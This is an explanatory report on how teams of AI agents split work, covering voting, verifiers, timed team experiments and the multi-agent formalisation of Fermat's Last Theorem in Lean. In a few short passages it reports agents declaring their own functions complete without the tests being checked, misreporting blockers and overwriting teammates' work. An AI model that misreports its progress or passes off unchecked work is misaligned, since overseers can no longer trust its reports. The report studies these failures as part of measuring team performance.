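MAKER also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or in the wrong format, and generates a new one. It treats both as signs of faulty reasoning. In the experiments, about 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much. The main benefit of discarding answers was that the first two votes were both wrong on fewer moves.

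The full run used more than three million answers and made no mistakes. The first three votes settled the great majority of moves. Each further vote cut the number still undecided by a roughly constant factor, though one move took 18 rounds.

### What made the puzzle easy

Every prompt told the agents how to solve the puzzle, and Cognizant describes the result as carrying out a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the method to separate following a plan from finding one, and they note that models often produce the same method without being given it. In research, however, finding the plan is often most of the work.

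A computer program of a few lines can also solve the puzzle without a mistake. A formula even gives the position after any number of moves, so a million workers could each work out a different move at the same time. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they were testing whether language models can carry out very long tasks, and a puzzle with known answers is convenient for that. That is reasonable, but it makes MAKER's success evidence about the reliability of long chains, not about whether such chains are necessary.

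Voting was also unusually simple. A position in the Towers of Hanoi never allows more than three legal moves, and the method picks out exactly one of them, so right answers always match. In other tasks, good answers can differ. If five agents write five different good paragraphs, correct proofs or correct programs, each gets only one vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide which answers are equivalent, but that model can make mistakes too. They report promising early results with a version in which agents themselves divide up a multiplication of large numbers and vote on how to do it.

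Shared errors are the most serious problem. The formula requires r to be above one half at *every* step, which an average of 99.9% doesn't guarantee. Suppose that at one move the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. The right answer then wins 23% of the time with a margin of three and less than 2% with a margin of ten, so one such move among a million is enough to spoil the run.

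Even rare shared errors limit how reliable voting can make a chain. In the chain with r = 0.99, suppose that one in ten mistakes is shared by every copy. Each step then has a 0.1% chance of an error that no vote can remove. However many workers vote, a chain of 100 steps is correct at most 90% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps at most 37% of the time, the same as 100 steps without voting.

Errors in the MAKER experiment were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. The number was much higher when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. With those answers discarded, the remaining shared errors were few enough for voting to overcome, but Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate could cause a longer or less uniform task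 to fail. They suggest rewording the question for each agent or using different models, though whole attempts at hard problems have shown that different models often fail in the same places too.

### Voting and checking

A true verifier tests the answer itself, regardless of how many workers gave it. Suppose a hundred workers say that 8,051 is 89 × 91, and one says it is 83 × 97. Multiplying each pair shows that the hundred are wrong, because 89 × 91 is 8,099, and that the one is right. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between MAKER's voting, which relies on random repetition, and checks that can certify a result.

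With a perfect verifier, a lone worker who repeats every failed step completes the chain of 100 steps in about 101 rounds on average, with every step right. Three voters make 300 attempts and still get the chain wrong 3% of the time. The verifier's advantage over voting is much greater on hard steps. If r is 0.01 and most workers make the same mistake, voting will nearly always produce that mistake, while a verifier will reject it and accept the first right answer.

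The verifier has to test for the errors that matter. In the Towers of Hanoi, a program that checks the rules would reject a large disk placed on a small one, even if every agent had voted for the move. But it would accept a legal move that takes the stack back towards where it started. To catch that error, the program would have to compute the right move, and then it could make the move itself. Verifiers save the most work when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as it is for the factors of a number and for proofs of lemmas written in Lean.

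An imperfect verifier can still help a good deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the workers'. If it accepts every right answer and catches 99% of wrong ones, a single worker with r = 0.99 completes 100 steps correctly about 99% of the time, which is more often than three voters do. But if the verifier is another copy of the model that made the mistake, it may accept the wrong answer for the same reason the first copy gave it.

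## What have experiments with teams of AI agents found?

The formulas so far mostly describe ideal workers. Real agents misunderstand each other, wait for each other and overwrite each other's files, so only experiments can show how much of the predicted gain they achieve. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) timed teams on tasks with the same amount of work but different dependencies. They released the study in March 2026 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November.

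Each team had to write twenty short functions in the programming language Python, and each function came with an exact description and a set of tests. The functions made up a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a program for drawing graphics. A team had one to five copies of the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The dependencies came in three versions:

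| Version | Functions in one chain | Functions outside the chain | Amdahl's limit for five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.2 |

When the researchers assigned the functions beforehand, teams working on the highly serial version were only 1.13 times as fast as one agent on average and used 5.8 times as many tokens. On the highly parallel version, teams were typically about 2.2 times as fast, well below Amdahl's limit. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams accounted for most of this shortfall. The Claude teams, analyzed separately, were not significantly below the limit.

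Amdahl's limit is also too low for the mixed version, as it was for the project with six separate chains. One agent could write the chain of ten functions while another wrote the other ten. If all functions take equally long, two agents could then be twice as fast as one, though Amdahl's law gives a maximum speedup of only 1.33 for two agents.

The experiment's rules imposed part of the order. One chain included a function for the mean of a list and another for the variance, which uses the mean. The descriptions specified what each function would do, so an agent could have written the variance function before the mean function was finished. But in some runs one agent had the whole chain, and in runs where agents chose their own functions, the software stopped them from claiming a function until the ones before it were complete. In one of these latter runs, an agent reported for 13 consecutive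 rounds that function 5 was blocking it, although it also reported that the code for functions 6 to 16 was written and passed the tests. The experiment therefore measured the effect of enforcing an order that these functions may not have needed.

### Where the time went

Teams whose agents chose their own functions had a median speedup of 0.88, so a typical team was slower than a single agent. The median was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the functions.

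Some of the loss came from conflicts. Agents edited the same file at once, replaced files that a teammate had finished, or started on functions that depended on others not yet written. In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 under fixed assignments.

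Agents also spent whole rounds talking without finishing anything, and larger teams sent more messages. In one run, 45% of the replies achieved nothing. Many came from an idle agent that congratulated its teammate on each finished function and offered to help.

When assignments were fixed, no other agent could take over a slow agent's work. The median delay from waiting for the slowest agent was 2.6 seconds per round, compared with 1.4 seconds when agents could pick up whatever was unfinished. However, the conflicts and messages took more time than this flexibility saved.

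The results for self-organising teams are probably too favourable. Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated the runs that had not finished within the allowed number of rounds, which happened 60 times with GPT-5.2. Agents also declared their own functions complete, and the software did not check that the finished code passed its tests.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports a similar difficulty with pairs. According to the computer scientist Diyi Yang, the best coding agents in that study lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared the work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens larger teams used to build web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, so beyond eight, total token use grew faster than the team. Eight agents weren't necessarily the fastest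 team, because token counts don't measure time.

### Dividing one agent's budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how often teams succeed, not how fast they work. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with up to four agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. In the simplest kind, the agents worked separately and software combined their answers. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work. In the third, the agents talked among themselves, and the fourth had both a lead agent and discussion among the agents.

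The largest gain was on financial analysis. A single agent succeeded on 34.9% of the tasks on average, while a team with a leader succeeded on 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. This work is easy to divide. In one task, one agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings, a third looked at the effect on operations, and the leader combined their findings.

The largest loss was on PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft. A single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while the teams succeeded between 17.0% and 34.6% of the time. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a leader assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already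 see the inventory.

In an ordered task, spare agents could stand idle, which would leave the success rate unchanged. The teams did worse because Kim and colleagues gave each team about the same total number of turns as the single agent, so each member had fewer turns and used some of them on messages. The experiment therefore shows the effect of dividing one agent's turns among several agents, which is different from adding agents with turns of their own.

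The agents that worked separately had the worst result on PlanCraft, 17.0%. This doesn't conflict with the any-heads formula, because nobody picked out the successful attempt, so the teams could not benefit from making several.

Finance and crafting may have differed for a reason other than order. In a retitled version of their paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues found that a single agent's performance was the best predictor of a team's effect. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, a team was unlikely to help. Financial analysis was below that threshold and crafting was above it, so either order or single-agent performance could explain the difference.

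Results on a third benchmark, Workbench, suggest that order matters as well. Its office tasks have few steps that must wait for others. A single agent succeeded on 62.9% of them, also above the threshold, but teams did between 11% worse and 6% better in relative terms, compared with at least 39% worse on crafting. However, Kim and colleagues gave finance (0.41) and crafting (0.42) almost the same score for difficulty and dependence between steps. They attributed the difference in team results between those two benchmarks to how easily the work divides, which they judged from records of the runs.

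### Sharing a breakthrough

Agents can help each other with an ordered task if they all attempt the current step and share each success. Park and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games without instructions. Each game has six to ten levels to clear in order, and later levels build on what the player learned earlier. The agents had no leader or fixed roles. They kept a shared log of what they had tried and what had worked, and each had the same budget as an agent working alone.

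| Agents | Solved when sharing | Solved when separate | Separate agents needed to match the sharing team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

A sharing team of three was thus equivalent to about 4.3 times as many separate agents, and a sharing team of five to about 6.6 times as many. Two team sizes are too few to show that the advantage keeps growing as teams get larger.

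Sharing helps here for the same reason as in the coin model. Suppose a game has ten levels, and the time an agent takes to work out each one is exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. A single agent needs ten hours on average, and the quickest of five separate agents needs about 6.6. If the five share each discovery, the group finishes a level as soon as one agent works it out, which takes 12 minutes on average, so the game takes two hours on average.

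Sharing makes a larger difference to the chance of finishing by a deadline. With five hours for the ten levels, the sharing team almost always finishes, while at least one of the separate agents finishes about 15% of the time. With 20 levels and ten hours, the separate agents' chance falls below 2%, because one agent must be lucky for twice as long. The sharing team doesn't need any one agent to stay lucky, because a different member can be the lucky one at each level.

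The games showed the same pattern. Teams of five that shared came within five levels of the end in 64% of runs, compared with 53% for five separate agents, and finished the game 3.6 times as often. Sharing teams solved one game in 65% of their tries, while no single agent solved it in 64 tries. But the average gain came from only a few games. Sharing teams of five never finished 21 of the 25 games, and they got slightly less far than separate agents on seven games.

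A team of five agents can be compared fairly with five separate agents or with a single agent given five times as long. Park and colleagues tried the second comparison on two games. Even with the extra time, the single agent never finished the game that no single agent had solved before. It also failed on the other game, where the team succeeded 15% of the time. In principle, a single agent can imitate a team of five by taking five approaches in turn, so the team's advantage came partly from the single agent's poor use of its extra time. A better method for a single agent might reduce that advantage.

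### Building on a failed idea

Sharing also helped when the steps were not known in advance. In another experiment, agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. A scoring program measured how much of the rectangle the pieces filled, so the agents could check every change.

The best of 20 teams of three filled 94.5% of the space after three hours, while the best of 60 single agents filled 88.3%. The earlier record was 89.4%. In the winning team, one agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its program was too slow to benefit. A second agent read the suggestion in the log, wrote a faster version and tried every way of turning each piece. A third agent then also counted contact with the walls of the box. The idea had barely raised the score for half an hour, so the agent that suggested it might have abandoned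 it if working alone.

The same method worked with a newer model. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to make the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Their program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best program written by a person and 3,160 for the best from four agents working separately. The team ran only once, so chance may account for part of the difference.

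### When separate agents did better

Agents that share their work start out behind agents that work separately. In the digit task, the team was behind for about the first hour. On the puzzle games, the separate agents led until each had written about 400,000 tokens. When five agents had to split one agent's budget, they did worse than a single agent on both games that Park and colleagues tested. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' results on crafting, where the team also had to split one agent's budget.

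Sharing work also failed to help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands to a computer. A single attempt succeeded 52.5% of the time. Two agents that shared their work succeeded 60.7% of the time, and when two agents worked separately, at least one succeeded 62.4% of the time. Each team was run only twice, so the small difference between sharing and working separately could be chance, but sharing clearly gave no large gain.

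The tasks need many steps, but the official check comes only at the end. The tests available along the way can miss important faults. In one task that involved setting up a mailing list, the tests checked that people could subscribe but not that announcements reached them. A team that can't tell real progress from apparent progress has nothing reliable to share. In Park and colleagues' formula, the number of shareable steps then falls to one, so a sharing team is no faster than separate agents.

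Sharing can even do harm, because agents that read each other's notes may all follow the same idea. Five agents that split into two groups, each following one approach, search only as fast as two agents. The pair on Terminal-Bench also produced only one result, while the separate agents produced two, either of which could succeed.

It is less clear whether sharing saves effort on separable work. Park and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which coordinated agents found more security flaws than agents working separately, but also used more tokens and searched more of the software. In the part that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. One flaw usually doesn't depend on another, so agents may save little work by learning of a teammate's discovery, beyond knowing where not to look.

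### When is it worth splitting the work?

Even work with no obvious dependencies can take longer when agents divide it. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of extra work that a single agent avoids. Each new worker has to rediscover things the planning agent already knew, and somebody has to reconcile results that may use different names, formats or assumptions.

Suppose four independent pieces of work take ten minutes each. One agent needs 40 minutes. Four agents need ten minutes plus any time that splitting the work adds, so splitting is faster only if it adds less than 30 minutes. If the pieces instead take 30, four, three and three minutes, the total is still 40 minutes, but four agents need at least 30 because they must wait for the longest piece, so splitting must add less than ten.

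SquidAgent makes this comparison before each stage of a project. Language models were poor at predicting how long they would take, partly because they gave the time a person would need. They were better at predicting how much they would write, so the system compares token counts instead of minutes. It splits a stage only if the predicted saving exceeds a safety margin.

SquidAgent also reduces the overhead of dividing work among agents. Each worker starts with a copy of the planning agent's conversation, and the planning agent writes down shared names and formats before the workers begin. On nine tasks, SquidAgent was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The method suits tasks that consist mostly of writing, because the number of tokens is a poor predictor of how long a worker will wait for a web page or a long calculation.

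Agents can also learn to divide work better. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained a main agent that answers difficult questions by sending helpers to search the web. They measured the critical path in *tool calls* (single actions such as a search), counting the main agent's own calls plus those of the busiest helper in each group it sent out.

For example, if the main agent makes 10 calls and its three helpers make 4, 6 and 20, the critical path is 30 calls and the work is 40. Dividing the work by the critical path gives an apparent speedup of 1.33. A fourth helper that made 20 useless calls would raise this figure to 2 without producing the answer any sooner. Wu and colleagues therefore looked at the length of the critical path and the accuracy of the answers as well as the ratio.

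A common way to train such a team is to reward every agent when the final answer is right and penalise every agent when it is wrong. A helper that found good evidence is then penalised for the main agent's mistake, and a misleading helper is rewarded if the main agent ignores it and answers correctly. Wu and colleagues had another model judge each helper's report during training, and used its judgements to remove these undeserved penalties and rewards. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, this raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and shortened the critical path by 24.5%, compared with giving every agent the same reward or penalty.

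The training did not reward speed. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that better reports shortened the path because the main agent had fewer searches to repeat. The measure leaves out differences in how long calls take, so a path with a quarter fewer calls may not save a quarter of the time.

### Why the results differ

Experiments on ordered tasks seem to give conflicting results. Compared with single agents, teams did worse at crafting, barely better on a chain of functions, and far better at puzzle games. The difference between any-heads and all-heads tasks explains much of this variation.

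| Case | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any-heads | M1-Parallel, three teams racing on the same question | 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast |
| Separable all-heads | Mieczkowski and colleagues, 18 of 20 functions independent | About 2.2 times as fast |
| Separable all-heads | Kim and colleagues, financial analysis | Success rose from 34.9% to 63.1% |
| Ordered all-heads, easy steps | Mieczkowski and colleagues, chain of 16 functions | 1.13 times as fast |
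| Ordered all-heads, easy steps | Kim and colleagues, crafting | Success fell from 56.8% to 34.6% or less |
| Ordered all-heads, hard steps | Park and colleagues, puzzle games | 8.0% for five sharing agents, 2.2% for five separate ones |
| Joint all-heads | Park and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | 60.7% for two sharing agents, 62.4% for two separate ones |

A team can speed up an ordered task by at most 1/p, where p is the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds. A current model can nearly always write a short function from an exact description, so p is close to 1 and a second attempt at the same function adds almost nothing. On the later levels of the puzzle games, p was very low, and five agents all trying the current level were much more likely to solve it than one. The packing and digit tasks were similar, since each improvement was hard to find and easy to check.

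The real tasks fit the cases only roughly. Financial analysis includes a final step that must wait for all the others. The Terminal-Bench tasks had some useful checks along the way, so they were not fully joint. None of the studies measured p for each step, which would be the most direct test of the formula.

### Small teams and older models

Most of these controlled comparisons used at most five agents, though Anthropic's study used 45, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. Small teams reveal little about how the time spent communicating grows with team size. In the earlier task with five ordered days and 95 shared ones, the way a thousand workers communicated made an enormous difference to how long they took. Five workers would finish in 24.4 days if every pair had to talk and in 24.3 if they reported up a tree, a difference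 too small for any experiment on agents to detect. The largest teams so far, with 1,000 and 10,000 agents, worked on mathematical proofs and were not part of controlled comparisons like these.

The models were also weaker than the best available in December 2026. The strongest in Kim and colleagues' main experiments were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Park and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the puzzle games because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve them easily, which would leave little room for a team to improve. A stronger model raises p on any given task, so a team adds less there, but it also makes harder tasks feasible, and p is low again on those. Stronger models may also be better at dividing work and writing useful messages, but experiments with older models can't measure any such improvement.

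## Can a proof be divided among agents once its plan is known?

A long mathematical proof seems poorly suited to a thousand agents, who would apparently have to prove its lemmas in order. The theorem rests on lemmas that rest on other lemmas, in long chains, and one false lemma can invalidate every result that depends on it.

But someone who uses a lemma needs to know only what it says, not how to prove it. Take three lemmas about odd numbers:

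- Lemma 1: the square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8.
- Lemma 2: the fourth power of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16.
- Lemma 3: the eighth power of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 32.

The chain ends with the theorem that the eighth powers of any two odd numbers differ by a multiple of 32. For 3 and 1, the difference is 6,561 - 1 = 6,560, which is 205 × 32.

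Lemmas 2 and 3 each follow from the previous lemma by squaring. A worker can derive lemma 3 from lemma 2 before anyone has proved lemma 2. If lemma 2 holds, the fourth power is 16k + 1 for some whole number k. Its square is 256k² + 32k + 1, and the first two terms are multiples of 32.

Suppose a proof consists of three lemmas and a theorem, and each takes a day to prove. If workers have to prove them in order, they need four days, however many workers there are. If all four statements are fixed at the start, four workers can finish in one day. Fixing the statements turns an ordered all-heads task into a separable one, but someone still has to find the right statements first.

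Lean has a placeholder for a missing proof, the word "sorry". Lemma 2 without a proof looks like this:

```
theorem lemma_2 (x : ℤ) (hx : Odd x) : x ^ 4 % 16 = 1 := by
  sorry
```

The first line means that if x is an odd whole number, then x⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16. Lean lets other proofs use lemma 2 as if it were proved, but it gives a warning. Anyone can use Lean to check whether a finished theorem still depends on a "sorry" in any result it relies on.

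The workers also have to avoid loops. If one proves A by assuming B, and another proves B by assuming A, both arguments can be valid even though neither statement has been proved. Someone therefore has to check the whole graph at the end, as well as the separate pieces.

### When a statement is false or too weak

Assuming an unproved lemma is a form of speculation, and it can fail in two ways. First, the lemma may be false as stated. Suppose somebody writes 32 instead of 16 in lemma 2. The lemma is now false, because the fourth power of 3 is 81, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 32. A worker can still derive lemma 3 from it without making a mistake, but the derivation doesn't prove lemma 3.

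An error in lemma 2 may not spread far. Once somebody corrects the lemma, the worker has to prove lemma 3 again from the corrected version. Lemma 3 hasn't changed, so the proof of the theorem, which uses only lemma 3, is still good. The repairs stop at the first statement that is still true and strong enough for the steps after it, whereas in a line-by-line calculation a wrong number usually spoils all the later lines. The whole plan fails only if no true version of the lemma is strong enough for what comes next.

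The second problem is a lemma that is true but too weak. Suppose lemma 2 states only that the fourth power leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. The square of 8k + 1 is 64k² + 16k + 1, which guarantees a remainder of 1 only when dividing by 16. The worker on lemma 3 gets stuck, and the worker on lemma 2 may finish a correct proof that nobody can use. A weak lemma can be harder to notice than a false one because it has no counterexample.

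Both workers and agents can look for false statements directly. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where people's own AI agents work together on Lean proofs and can submit either a proof or a disproof of a statement. One example is the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. It states that if you pick more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one of them has √n or more picked neighbours. The main proof rests on three lemmas about matrices (tables of numbers), and an agent can write it before anyone has proved the lemmas. One agent built part of the proof on a statement that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing condition for a boundary case, and the new version completed that part of the proof.

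### Keeping agents out of each other's way

The simplest way for a team to use Lean's placeholder, "sorry", is to write all the statements into shared files and let agents replace each "sorry" with a proof. Chen and colleagues explain that this works badly with many agents because they interfere with each other when they edit the same files, and because Lean has to reprocess every file that depends on one that changes. Earlier large projects sent all their changes through a single queue, which became the bottleneck even though the lemmas could be proved in parallel.

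Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proofs. Nobody can change a statement after posting it, so a correction must be posted as a new statement. A proof can use any other statement on the platform, including one that nobody has proved, and Lean checks it against those statements alone. An agent working on lemma 1 therefore never has to load the theorem. When the last missing lemma gets a proof, the platform automatically marks the results that depend on it as proved.

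People need to check only the main statement, the definitions it uses and a few important milestones. Agents can add any number of intermediate lemmas. An oddly worded lemma does no harm if it is proved and helps prove the main statement, because Lean checks that the main statement follows.

The number of agents alone is a poor guide to how much such a project can do. In one earlier project, 30,000 agent runs took a week to formalise a combinatorics textbook, that is, to rewrite it so that a computer could check every step. They produced 130,000 lines of Lean at an estimated cost of $100,000. On Prove2Me, six agents wrote 151,000 lines for a different textbook in 13 days, using two people's ordinary subscriptions. Chen and colleagues point out that the six agents also used newer models, so the improvement can't be due to the platform alone.

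### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. It filled 129 pages across two papers, the shorter written with Richard Taylor, and relied on a lot of earlier work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has been leading a project, funded from 2024 to 2029, to formalise a proof in Lean.

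In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced a complete formal proof. Dozens of agents wrote it over 11 days in August, using about six billion output tokens. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics.

Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress at first but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, adds that they lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. Even so, these attempts produced about 7% of the lines in the finished proof, excluding automatically generated text.

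The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, who ran the project at Anthropic, had designed with colleagues at Columbia. Its shared dependency graph showed every statement and the smaller statements that agents had split it into. Any agent could ask which unproved statements were ready to work on, so no agent had to remember the whole project. So the same model may fail or succeed at a separable task depending on whether its copies can see what is left to do.

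People wrote only one line of mathematics for the run, the statement of the final theorem. Peng also occasionally commented on priorities, for example asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. The agents worked out the other statements themselves, following a published account of Wiles's argument and adapting some files from Buzzard's project and another public project.

Agents often finished later parts of the proof before the earlier parts they relied on. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, one part had all sixteen of its steps in place by day 9, but they depended on a basic result that nobody had proved. Two of the deepest parts, a theorem of Kenneth Ribet's and a central step of Wiles's argument, were still unfinished on the last evening. At 10 pm on day 11, an agent proved the last open statement. Within seconds, the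 platform marked both parts and Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, because everything that depended on that statement already had a proof.

Such a large graph is bound to contain mistakes. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, not counting about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files. If one theorem in a thousand had been stated wrongly at first, about 30 would have been false. Agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. On day 9 they found a false statement, corrected it, and proved the whole branch that contained it in less than three hours. On day 11 a false lemma passed one agent's review, but a second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Little work was lost because nobody had yet written a proof that used the lemma.

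The agents were much worse at judging how long a step would take. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. Another step they expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes, mainly because an agent had already proved the hard part in another form. This makes it hard to decide where a large team should put its workers, since nobody can reliably tell which chain of lemmas will take longest.

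Prove2Me had checked each of the 29,511 proofs only against the statements that proof used. The next morning, Anthropic's team recompiled all the proofs outside the platform, and a day later they built the whole tree as one Lean project. Two independent checking programs then accepted the project, so the tree has no missing proofs or circular dependencies.

Agents working separately duplicated each other's work. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and agents declared one basic lemma again in more than 300 files. About a fifth of all the lines are copies. The agents could work without waiting for each other partly because they proved the same small results many times.

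### A thousand agents in 28.7 hours

In November, Anthropic repeated the formalisation with 1,000 agents and an early version of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. The new team used neither Prove2Me nor a researcher's advice.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | One-seventh as long |
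| Statements supplied | The final theorem | The final theorem and 59 milestones |
| Work reused from earlier runs | About 7% of the final lines, from failed attempts | 47 proved lemmas |
| Direction during the run | Occasional comments from people | Automatic reminders of the time left |
| Shared record of the work | Prove2Me | An ordinary database and Git |

Martin says that Anthropic gave the agents a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof and the definitions they needed, named one agent as leader, and assigned the other 999 to help. The leader had to divide the work without being told how.

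Hardware limited earlier teams to about 100 agents when they all shared one machine. More than half of Anthropic's runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. This limit was unrelated to the structure of the proof. Anthropic avoided it by giving each agent its own small virtual machine, but the agents then needed the database to share their work.

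According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа*, the team's leader set up five database tables in the first ten minutes, for assigning tasks, publishing plans, sharing notes, listing subtasks and recording finished work. The leader then assigned 16 or 17 agents to each of the 60 statements.

After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The helpers judged another 47 too hard for the time available, so the leader set those aside and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten. The team proved all ten in about 70 minutes and returned to the harder ones. As the run went on, helpers increasingly created and took on subtasks without waiting for the leader, so a thousand agents no longer depended on one agent to assign their work.

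The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, in the special case that Wiles's argument starts from. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at less than 1%. When almost everything else was done, the leader assigned about 750 helpers to it. They divided any piece that was too large into smaller ones that agents could prove at the same time, which produced a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. They finished after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

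Even this part of the work had to be done partly in order. Agents can prove a lemma and the lemmas below it at the same time, but only once somebody has written them all down. A subtask on the tenth level doesn't exist until an agent has split the one above it. If each level took one round, the tree would need at least ten rounds, and 2,418 subtasks would be enough for about 240 agents to get a new one each round. The other 500 agents could still have helped by trying the same hard lemmas.

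The leader may also have started the longest chain too late. The leader sent most of the team to Langlands–Tunnell only when nearly everything else was finished, like the team in the earlier example that does 50 independent steps first and starts its ten-step chain on the fifth day. An earlier start might have saved several hours. But the leader had good reason to doubt that the team could prove Langlands–Tunnell at all, and in the first run other parts of the proof had finished last.

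### How much did the extra agents help?

The second run was about nine times as fast as the first, but this doesn't measure the speedup from adding agents, because too many other things changed.

The token counts give a rough idea of where the ninefold gain came from. The second team wrote about 70 million tokens an hour, three times the first team's rate of about 23 million, and needed only a third as many tokens in total.

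Extra agents can explain the higher rate, but they don't obviously explain why the job took less writing, since large teams usually write more in total. A stronger model, the supplied lemmas and milestones, and better reuse of shared results could all have reduced the total, but we can't tell from the two runs how much each contributed. The model may also explain part of the higher rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, which was roughly comparable to the model in the first run. If the whole 30% applied here, the larger team would account for a factor of about 2.3.

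That is a small increase for so many more agents. Even if "dozens" meant 99, each agent in the first team wrote more than three times as many tokens an hour as each agent in the second. Agents in the second team may have spent more time waiting for Lean or for work, or the two runs may have counted agents differently. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of progress, since a short proof that took a lot of searching may be worth more than a long one.

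The newer model clearly mattered, and a large team of copies of the older one didn't make up for the difference. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, reports that on a separate Anthropic test based on the same formalisation, the best score of Anthropic's models with the largest team rose from 21% to 35% with Fable 5.2.

Nobody has timed a single agent on the whole proof, so the speedup as defined in this report is unknown. For a very rough estimate, suppose a lone agent needed the same two billion tokens and wrote 100 a second without a break. It would take about 230 days, so the thousand agents would be about 190 times as fast. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because a lone agent would have to wait for Lean but wouldn't have to explain its work to teammates. It might also never finish. A proper test would give the same model the same statements and lemmas and change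 only the number of agents.

Even without that test, the two runs show that a proof with deep dependencies can keep a very large team busy. Proving 29,511 theorems one after another in 11 days would have left about 32 seconds for each. Agents could work in parallel because the theorems were already divided into statements, or because agents could divide them further as they went.

The second team started with much of that division already done. The 59 milestones laid out the main steps to the theorem, so the agents didn't have to find them or worry that they had chosen the wrong ones. The first team had to write its own statements, but it too could follow a published proof. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

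Mathematicians had proved every major step decades earlier, so an agent that assumed Ribet's theorem before anyone had proved it in Lean ran almost no risk that the theorem was false. The main risk was that another agent had misstated it.

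## Can many agents find a new proof faster than a few?

When agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, Wiles's proof had been in print for 31 years. Someone looking for a new proof has no such list of steps to assign to them, and often learns which lemma to try next only after an attempt fails.

Finding a new proof combines several kinds of task. Choosing a route is an any-heads task, because only one route has to work and different groups can try different ones. Proving the parts of a route is an all-heads task, and agents can do some of it side by side once somebody has stated the parts. Revising a route after it fails is ordered work, because agents can't learn from a failure until it happens.

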